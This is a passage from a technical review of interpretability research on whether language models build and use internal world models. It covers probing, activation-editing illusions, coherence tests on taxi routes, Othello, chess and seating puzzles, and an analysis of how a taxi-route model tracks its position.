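In a second task, the model had to infer a rule after the walk. It saw examples such as "apple → piano" and "river → glove", in which the second word is two steps below the first, and had to complete "chair →" with "stone". The models scored about 40% on the 16-word grid, whether the rule was one step or two, and usually did worse on other layouts. Picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule. When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models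 scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

They describe the representations as largely "inert". That fits the results, but they did not edit the activations, so the evidence is indirect. The models may never have used the grid, even to continue the walk, because a model can find a neighbouring word by looking up what followed the current word earlier in the text. The grid representation could then be a side effect of words occurring near each other, as with the months and cities in word embeddings.

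Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but only on the simpler layouts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, had some success with words along a line but failed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly once they had the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues could not inspect these models' activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models had failed to build the map or to use it.

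### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Successful edits are the best evidence that a model uses a representation, but an edit can produce the expected output by a route the model never takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Imagine an activation with only two numbers, $(x, y)$. The value of $x$ differs between prompts A and B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $y$, and a high value would make the model answer "Paris", but $y$ is 0 for both prompts. Say the activations are $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$. Now copy A's value into B along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave the rest of B alone:

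$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The edit took the difference between the prompts from $x$, which does nothing, and moved it into $y$, which is 0 on ordinary prompts. This switched on $y$, and the model answers "Paris". A researcher might wrongly conclude from this answer that $v$ is where the model stores the difference.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in a task about which of two people in a sentence receives something. A trained direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the computation, and they argue that edits there are less prone to the illusion. Wu and colleagues disputed how often such illusions occur in practice.

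Copying the whole activation reveals the problem in the example. It turns $h_B$ into $(1, 0)$, but $y$ stays at 0, so the answer doesn't change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example, copying along the other diagonal would change $y$ to −1, which cancels the +1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

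Directions that researchers train to change the output often have a larger effect than the whole activation. In one published benchmark, the effect was typically two to three times as large. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training goal from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect alone is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found the right direction.

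Edits can also create activations that no ordinary input produces. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the vertical coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this happens for most shapes. They also found such shifts with three widely used methods, including the kind of edit used to study binding IDs. The shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but a problem if it activates a mechanism that is normally inactive.

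Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether we can reject misleading edits by how far they move an activation from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which edits depended on them. Distance from the nearest natural activations did not reliably identify those edits. On a task about "he" and "she", edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

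Liu and Chen used a better test, which forced neurons further downstream to stay within their usual ranges and measured how much of the edit's effect survived. When a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test distinguished an edit that depended on it from a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

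In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine direction on a grammar task, about 30% of the edits that still succeeded did so. This suggests that these suspicious successes are rare in ordinary use and more common when an optimiser has to find some way to get the answer.

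The Othello edits look fairly safe by these standards. Nanda and colleagues used directions from probes trained only to read the board, not to change the moves. The edits also had to make several particular moves legal or illegal at once, which is unlikely to happen by accident through a silent pathway. The edit that made Llama-3-70B answer "beer", a drink that was wrong for both stories, is convincing for a similar reason. Edits that only make one expected word more likely, such as the one that made a model say "above", are less convincing. Adding a random direction of the same size should at least show whether any push that large would change the output.

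### Used for one task and idle for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives evidence that whether a model uses a representation depends on the task. The study, mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that most raises the model's tendency to say "spider" now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

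In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a question about the passage:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
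| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language? (a French sentence has been inserted) | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, "Spanish" could be read from the activations about equally well in every task. It controlled the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had almost no effect when the model had to continue the text or spot the foreign sentence. All of these tasks require information about the language, so the model evidently holds that information in more than one form. A probe that found "Spanish" would not show which form a task depends on.

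The same split appeared in reasoning with an unspoken step. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the unspoken step is "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. For 90 questions of this type, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of the unspoken step by a different method and split it in two. The part that their word directions could express made up only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, yet swapping it produced the matching new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the word directions at their original values. Most of what a probe would detect therefore contributed little to this kind of reasoning.

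When they instead deleted the ten most active word directions at each token, the model still wrote fluently, judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell close to zero under the strongest version of the deletion. Its accuracy on maths problems fell less when it could write out the steps.

Gurnee and colleagues chose directions for their effect on what the model says, so it is no surprise that swapping them changes what the model reports. The main discovery is that swapping them also changes the model's reasoning, though it often fails to produce the right new answer. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in sixteen kinds of question, the right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Some failures may come from the tool, because the directions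 cover only concepts that are a single token long. The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but the results about whether the model uses these directions don't depend on it.

### What each kind of result supports

From weakest to strongest, the tests support these claims:

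1. **A probe succeeds.** A decoder of that power can recover the property from the activations. The same might be true of the raw input.
2. **The probe also beats the right controls**, such as random labels, an untrained network, simpler baselines or changed rules. The model probably did a good part of the work of computing or organising the information, though it may not use it.
3. **Erasing the property hurts more than erasing random directions.** The model needs something in those directions for that task, possibly a related property. If erasing does no harm, the model doesn't need what a linear probe can read at that layer, but it may have used it earlier or hold it in another form.
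4. **An edit produces the expected output.** The network can respond to the direction. If researchers trained the direction to have that effect, it may work through a pathway that ordinary inputs leave silent.
5. **An edit produces specific outputs that only the content of the representation predicts**, random directions don't, and the effect is no larger than that of copying the whole activation. This is good evidence that the model causally uses the representation for that task.
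6. **The same edit changes the answers to many different questions in the matching way.** The model can draw on the representation for more than the task that revealed it. Even then, the representation may be wrong about states that nobody tested.

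## Can a model perform well with an incoherent picture of its world?

Probes and edits examine how a model represents particular states. Vafa and colleagues (2024) designed tests that use only a model's outputs to check whether it treats a whole domain consistently. They trained transformers that gave near-perfect directions through Manhattan, but found that the models often treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places.

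### Why the next move is a weak test

The tests apply to any domain that a finite automaton can describe. An automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. Othello and a taxi's journey through a street grid both fit this description.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives a way to tell an automaton's states apart without seeing them. If the automaton has no duplicate states, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. When they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, but it may be long, so testing only the next token can miss the difference.

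The Connect Four example from Section 1, with its seven columns of 1,000 cells, shows how badly it can miss. The state is the number of discs in each column, from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

A program that guesses uniformly among the columns in Connect Four can make an illegal move only when a column is full. In a smaller version of the game, Vafa and colleagues compare two different boards that share about 8.8 × 10^27 legal continuations of 29 moves. They also prove that a model that predicts the legal next tokens exactly after every sequence has recovered the whole automaton that defines which sequences are legal, but a model that is right 99% of the time may have recovered almost none of it.

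### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues test two parts of coherence separately. The compression test checks whether a model treats all sequences that lead to the same state alike, and the distinction test checks whether it treats different states differently. In both tests, a model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

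Take a tiny version of the game with two columns, L and R, of two cells each. Compare the sequence "L" with the sequence "R". Either column is a legal next move after both, so the next token can't separate them. Longer continuations can. After "L", column R still has room for two discs, while after "R" it has room for one. Three continuations are legal after "L" and become illegal after "R" only at their last move: RR, LRR and RLR. Vafa and colleagues call this set the boundary between the two states. Now suppose a model responds as follows:

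| Continuation | Legal after L | Legal after R | Model after L | Model after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | yes | no | accepts | rejects |
| LRR | yes | no | accepts | accepts |
| RLR | yes | no | accepts | accepts |
| LL | no | yes | accepts | rejects |

Let $D$ be all the continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not the second, and $B$ the boundary. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the same sets with "legal" replaced by "accepted by the model". Then

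$$\text{boundary recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{boundary precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Here it is 1/3, because the model separates the two sequences on RR but not on LRR or RLR. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Here it is 1/2, because the model's boundary contains RR, which is correct, and LL, which is backwards. The distinction test averages each score over many pairs of different states.

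The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL, which both leave one disc in each column. Because the state is the same, the model should accept the same continuations after both sequences. The pair scores 1 if the model does so and 0 otherwise.

A model needs to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The uniform guesser compresses perfectly because it responds to every sequence in the same way, but its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of states. A model that responded arbitrarily to each sequence would instead fail at compression.

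### Routes through Manhattan

New York's taxi records from early 2014 list where each ride began and ended but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues filled in the routes. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions, such as N or SW, until the taxi arrives. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

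Each model was trained on one of three datasets. The first contains the shortest route for each taxi ride. The second contains the shortest routes after random delays are added to each street, as if traffic varied. The third doesn't use the taxi records and contains random walks, which start at any intersection and turn at random. The models' routes between new pairs of places were valid 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of those from the model trained on the first dataset were the shortest possible.

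| Training routes | Training tokens | Next turn legal | Position decoded by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent on the two older measures, legal turns and decodable position, though none made only legal turns. But the model trained on shortest paths treated two routes to the same state alike in only a tenth of cases, and the model trained on random walks did so in half.

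The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one route. The pair failed if the model gave any step in those continuations a probability below 1% after the other route. This strictness doesn't explain the low score for shortest paths, which was still only 0.14 with 10 samples. It may matter more for random walks, for which the researchers didn't report results with fewer samples. The random-walk model scored 1.00 when continuations were one turn long and 0.50 when they ran to the destination.

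Vafa and colleagues asked the random-walk model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and drew the map that these routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained a turn that doesn't exist, it added the false street that let the route continue longest before the next problem. The resulting map contains streets labelled north-west that run east, and many streets that would have to be flyovers above other streets.

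A model with a perfect map and occasional slips might also produce a messy drawing. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random direction in 20% of them, the same share that the model got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not like random slips. They could still have clustered on particular kinds of route, such as very long ones, which the control doesn't test because it placed its mistakes at random.

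### What happens after one unexpected turn

An incoherent world model can cause practical problems when a route includes detours. While a model was giving directions, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one that still left the destination within reach. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
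| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes failed. Held-out shortest routes averaged about 39 turns, so roughly a third of them would have included any detour at all. A single unexpected turn was therefore usually enough to ruin a route, although a driver with a street map would work out a new one.

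The model failed after detours because it was trained only on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns. Those routes together still cover much of the street network, so a model that had stored the streets as a map, separately from the tendency to take the shortest way, could have used the map after a detour.

### Does more varied training make a model coherent?

The same contrast is even sharper in Othello. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the two networks from the original Othello study, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. The table includes an Othello version of the detour test, in which the researchers replaced a tenth of the network's moves with random legal ones.

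| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games passes the newer tests almost perfectly, which is good evidence that next-token training can produce a coherent world model, at least for a small world with plenty of data. Vafa and colleagues write that the two networks score similarly on the older tests, but this understates the difference, since the network trained on random games clearly scored better.

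Vafa and colleagues conclude that random data lead to more coherent models than realistic data, but their random datasets were also much larger. The taxi results help separate the effects of randomness and dataset size. The model trained on shortest paths with delays was the same size as the random-walk model and had over a third as many tokens, yet its compression was no better than that of the model trained on plain shortest paths. For routes, variety seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Random walks include every possible way through an intersection, including the many legal turns that shortest paths leave out.

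Changing the training objective has helped much less. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained new models on the shortest-path data and got nearly the same scores as before (0.108 for compression and 0.210 for distinction recall). They then trained models to predict up to eight tokens ahead, with an extra penalty that kept each prediction close to the activation the model would reach further along the route. Activations for two routes to the same state became more alike (their average cosine similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.85), but compression rose only to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

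Chess complicates the case for random data. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, using six sets of games and four training methods. They then tested each network against an attacker that played White and always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but all 24 networks made an illegal move in at least one game against the attacker. The table gives the share of these games in which a network trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, made an illegal move.

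| Network trained on | Game starts from | White plays random legal moves | White plays the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | opening from the training games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | opening from the training games | 11% | 39% |
| 16 million human games | 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The network trained on human games looked far sounder than the one trained on random games when both started from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to its preference for good moves, which keeps a game close to those it was trained on. Its advantage shrank after 60 random moves, though it still did no worse than the network trained on random games did from familiar openings. The comparison isn't clean, because the training sets differ in size and the starting positions differ too, but it is enough to doubt that random data always give a more coherent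 model.

The attack also shows how weak the original detour test was. In chess, replacing a move with the one the network gave the lowest probability did about as much damage as replacing it at random, and much less than the targeted attack. A model that performs well under random detours may still have gaps that a deliberate search would find.

Many of the networks also broke down abruptly once a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of game length. Part of the breakdown has a simpler explanation, which is that networks of this design learn a separate vector for every position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions past the limit.

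### Seating plans and general language models

The taxi and game networks were trained only on directions or moves. The title of MIT's article for the public, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), nevertheless refers to generative AI as a whole. The evidence on general language models comes from a smaller experiment with seating puzzles.

In these puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" together leave only one arrangement. So do "C is in seat 3" and "A is in seat 1". A model should therefore give the same verdict after either pair on whether a further statement, such as "C is two seats away from A", is possible. Vafa and colleagues asked about five further statements for each pair, and one difference in verdict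 failed it. The models could reason in writing before they answered. These are five of the eight models:

| Model | Puzzles solved when fully specified | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

In tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle but contradicted itself on most pairs of equivalent descriptions of the seating. If its contradictions were spread evenly, its compression score of 0.21 would mean that it changed its verdict on about one statement in four. That rate suggests more than rare slips, though a mistake in the written reasoning would lower the score just as much as a wrong picture of the seats. Vafa and colleagues write that no model's compression exceeded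 40%, but their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5. This discrepancy does not change the general result.

All eight models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far stronger, but tests related to compression and distinction still find inconsistencies in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared the scores that models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo gave to a chess position with their scores for transformed versions of it. Rotating a position without pawns should leave its value unchanged, apart from the effect of castling rights, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. But rotation caused larger errors than any other transformation for every model. In 818 cases, a model refused to score a rotated position, saying that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. Kimi K2 Turbo did much better on mirrored positions,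 where its scores were inconsistent in 35 of the 390 pairs in which it gave two ordinary scores.

The failures involving kings look like errors in reading the board from text, before any judgement about chess. But if a model reads one arrangement correctly and the rotated one wrongly, its picture of the board depends at least partly on how the text presents it.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* tested the chessboards that GPT-4o reconstructed from lists of moves by sampling four-move sequences that were legal on the reconstructed board and checking whether they were also legal on the real one. The share that were legal on the real board fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest, while a single next move remained almost always legal. As the paper points out, this measure is better than counting correct squares because a board missing only one king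 has more than 98% of its squares right, yet no legal chess can follow from it.

A newer set of models shows the same decline on simpler worlds. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives models the complete starting state of a small discrete world and a list of events, and asks for the complete final state. With no events, all six models returned the starting state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Every model sometimes gave a wrong state after the first part of a history but the correct state after more of it. This is some evidence against the idea that the models carry forward a single state, although a later event can also overwrite an earlier mistake.

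### What the tests assume

To test a model, Vafa and colleagues need to know the domain's automaton, which for Manhattan is a street map. Balogh and Jelasity need only a rule that determines which continuations are legal. They also set a lower standard, called soundness, which requires the model's chosen next token to be legal after every legal sequence. Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery also requires the model to allow every legal continuation. Theorists showed in 1967 that no learner can guarantee both soundness and this completeness from examples alone, even for languages that finite automata describe, whereas soundness by itself is achievable under reasonable assumptions. A model should therefore not be expected to recover the automaton exactly, and the scores are more informative as measures of how close it comes.

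The tests also treat unlikely moves as illegal. A model trained on shortest paths should give a very low probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, even if it has a perfect street map, and the distinction test then counts that turn as rejected. Part of the low recall for shortest paths may therefore reflect correct predictions about the training data. The low compression score is harder to explain this way. The shortest way onward depends only on the taxi's location and destination, so two routes to the same state should still lead to the same predictions, at least if the routes resemble those in training.

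The cut-off of 1% is also arbitrary. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a difference, while 2% and 90% count as agreement. The choice has a large effect on the taxi models:

| Threshold | Compression, shortest paths | Compression, random walks | Distinction recall, shortest paths | Distinction recall, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
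| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues say that no model passes both tests at any threshold. This is fair for shortest paths but too harsh for random walks, where at a threshold of 0.0001 the model separates almost all different states and treats routes to the same state alike about four times in five. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, avoid the threshold by measuring how much the model's probabilities differ between two sequences. Their definition requires a small difference when the sequences lead to the same state. When the states are different, it requires at least a set difference on the continuations that matter.

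All of these tests look only at outputs, so they can't locate the fault. In the chess experiments, Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer. In one attack, White tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. When this produced an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, at least for networks trained on large sets of games. For the network trained on human games, this happened about four times in five. In these cases, the network made the move even though its activations contained the information needed to reject it. The decoded board may no longer have affected the choice of move by the last layer, as in the last layers of the Othello networks. For the taxi models, Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model's compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 when they only moved the destination farther away,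 although the model's activations still identified the right intersection.

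## Do incoherent outputs prove that the internal map is incoherent?

A model's directions depend on its map of the streets and on how reliably it tracks the taxi's position on that map. If it loses track of the position, it can choose an impossible turn even if its map is right. Vafa and colleagues took the impossible streets implied by their taxi models' routes as evidence of a bad map. Quanta Magazine presented the finding the same way, as almost perfect directions without a coherent model of the street network.

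Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the model trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. They conclude that its map is accurate and that it fails because it sometimes loses track of its location. I think they are largely right about this model, but their results for the other taxi models suggest the opposite.

### Finding the intersections

To find how the model represents an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over many visits there and subtracted the average over all intersections:

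$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

Here $c_v$ is the average activation at intersection $v$. This gave one direction for each of 4,516 intersections. The decoder predicted the taxi's position by picking the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. A decoder this simple can do little to compute the position itself. At layer 18, for 99.6% of intersections, it was right on at least 90% of visits.

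They then moved the taxi inside the model. Suppose that intersections $X$ and $T$ are both one turn from the destination, but the taxi must go north from $X$ and west from $T$. The turns so far have put the taxi at $X$. At layer 11, the researchers changed the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the model uses these directions as the taxi's position, it should choose west after the edit. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested, the model chose the predicted turn in more than half the trials. In a sample of 200 trials, it chose the predicted turn 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections and 0% with no edit.

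A map must also contain the streets. The direction for an intersection indicates which turns are legal there. When the researchers applied the model's output step to it, they recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model also represents where each turn leads, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes predicted the correct one out of 4,516 for 89.2% of queries, including turns the taxi didn't take.

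The probes may have inferred some of the streets themselves, because the intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude (R² = 0.988), and a probe could learn that "north" means a short step uptown. Another test avoids this problem because it doesn't train a decoder. The researchers inserted one intersection's direction into an otherwise average run, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Smaller models that navigate better did much worse on this test, so a low score is not good evidence that a model lacks the streets. The evidence for streets is good, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

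### Tracking position and heading for the goal

The taxi model carries its position forward from turn to turn. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information stored at earlier turns, their accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of 27 to 34 moves. When they kept the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the information about which turns the taxi had taken left accuracy at 99.0%. Language models reading about boxes instead seem to combine the changes only when a question arrives. The taxi model, like Othello-GPT, needs the current state at every token.

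To choose among the legal turns, the model uses what the researchers call a goal compass. They sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing $\beta_k$ from the taxi to its destination and averaged each group to get $m_k$. Weighting these averages by the cosine and the sine of their bearings gave one axis each:

$$a_1 = \sum_k m_k \cos\beta_k, \qquad a_2 = \sum_k m_k \sin\beta_k$$

An activation's values along the two axes give an angle, like a compass needle. On new rides this angle was typically 18° away from the true bearing of the destination. When the researchers fixed the needle at a bearing of their choice for 12 moves, the taxi travelled in that direction, again with a typical error of 18°. They also deleted the two axes to see what the model would do without them:

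| Shortest distance to the destination, in moves | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches the destination, compass deleted | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Legal turns, compass deleted | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Deleting two random axes made almost no difference. Without its compass, the model still follows real streets but often misses the destination. An observer who saw only the missed destinations could not tell whether the map or the compass had failed.

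### How a wrong intersection takes over

The model's activations have only 1,600 dimensions, too few for 4,516 intersection directions to all be at right angles, so the model stores them in superposition. The directions are more crowded than they need to be, since 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48° from its nearest neighbour, so whenever the model marks one intersection, it partly marks others.

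A little algebra shows when this causes an error. After subtracting the overall average, write the activation as $w\,u_T + r$, where $u_T$ is the direction of the true intersection (scaled to length 1), $w$ is the strength of the position signal, and $r$ is everything else, at right angles to $u_T$. The true intersection then scores $w$. A wrong intersection whose direction $u_W$ lies at angle $\theta$ to the true one scores $w\cos\theta + r \cdot u_W$. It wins if

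$$r \cdot u_W > w\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If $w$ is 500, the noise $r$ must add about 165 to the score of a neighbour at 48° for that neighbour to score highest, but if $w$ falls to 250, half as much is enough. A weak signal also makes it easier for noise to give less similar intersections the highest score.

The signal becomes especially weak late in a ride when the taxi is still far from its destination. Rides in the training data typically started 9 moves from the destination, but the pairs of places that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the model's map were typically 32 moves apart. In Beckmann and colleagues' rides between such pairs, 5.4% of states were ones where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.1% in ordinary rides. These states accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

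This clustering helps explain why the control map by Vafa and colleagues looked so much cleaner than the model's own map. The control changed one randomly chosen direction in otherwise valid routes, so a single false street could often account for the error. After the model makes an illegal turn, the rest of its directions may not fit any real location, which would produce a messier map from the same number of faulty routes. Confirming this would require redrawing the map from repaired routes.

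If a model confuses two intersections where the same turns are legal, the confusion won't make its next turn illegal. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal turns, and for 91% of intersections, the direction representing the intersection inside the model is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. The intersections that the model is most likely to confuse therefore tend to permit the same turns, even if they are far apart. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing.

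The grouping appears early in training and largely persists. In a smaller model trained for 300,000 steps, the intersection directions gave the full set of legal turns for 98% of intersections after 3,000 steps, when the decoder could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. The model can predict legal turns well before it can tell similar intersections apart. The next-turn test also misses some errors because of the grouping, since a taxi that the model has placed at the wrong intersection will often still make a legal turn.

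### One slip from start to recovery

The following example shows a typical slip that the model recovers from. The two intersections and the turns are invented, but the signal strengths are the medians that Beckmann and colleagues measured.

1. Late in a ride, the taxi is at intersection A, where it can go north or east. The model's signal for A has weakened to 360. The typical noise along an intersection's direction is 56.
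2. The direction for intersection B has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the one for A, so B scores 234 from A's signal alone. If the noise adds more than 126, a little over twice its typical size, B overtakes A.
3. The taxi can also go north or east at B. The model picks east, which is legal at A, and the taxi moves to the next real intersection.
4. At the next token, the model combines this turn with its position estimates from several earlier tokens. Most of those were right, and the correct intersection becomes the strongest again.

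To test the last step, the researchers took 400 slips that the model had corrected at the next move and kept only the last three position estimates. The model then found the right intersection 43.5% of the time, compared with 74% in similar rides without a slip. It therefore needs a longer history after a slip than usual.

On difficult rides, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal on 1.52% of moves, and the model corrected the error within five moves 67.8% of the time. The remaining errors can lead to an illegal turn, especially when the true position signal is so weak that an intersection with different legal turns has a stronger one. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the activation just before each turn. They also measured how much the probability of an illegal turn fell when they removed the noise but left the true position signal unchanged.

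| Just before the illegal turn | Share of cases | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a fairly similar direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still promote illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| An intersection with a nearly unrelated direction is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, and noise is high | 16% | 74% |

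In most of the remaining cases, the model gave illegal turns a total probability below 0.1%, and sampling happened to pick one.

The researchers also deliberately caused slips by pushing activations towards a specific wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, the model's preferred turn became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a push in a random direction. Every illegal turn caused by the targeted push would have been legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. We would expect this from a model that applies a correct map to the wrong place, and I find it the best evidence for their account.

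### What the compression test measured

The random-walk model fails the compression test on about half of all pairs of routes. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs at the point where the two routes meet. Both routes decoded to the right intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

The differences arise later, during the continuations. A pair fails if any of its 30 continuations contains an improbable turn. For a destination 31 to 45 moves away, a continuation typically lasts 83 moves, so the test checks about 2,500 turns per pair. Many of these turns occur late and far from the goal, where the position signal weakens. This explains why the score collapsed when the researchers moved the destination farther away and changed nothing else. Illegal turns also rose, from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand moves.

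The compression score can also be too high, because two routes can agree on continuations that are wrong. After 200 steps of training, a smaller model scored 0.404, close to its final 0.484, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

The new evidence changes the explanation for the low score, but the model is still incoherent in the sense that it treats two routes to the same state differently. Decoding picks out only the strongest intersection, and the rest of the activation can depend on how the taxi got there.

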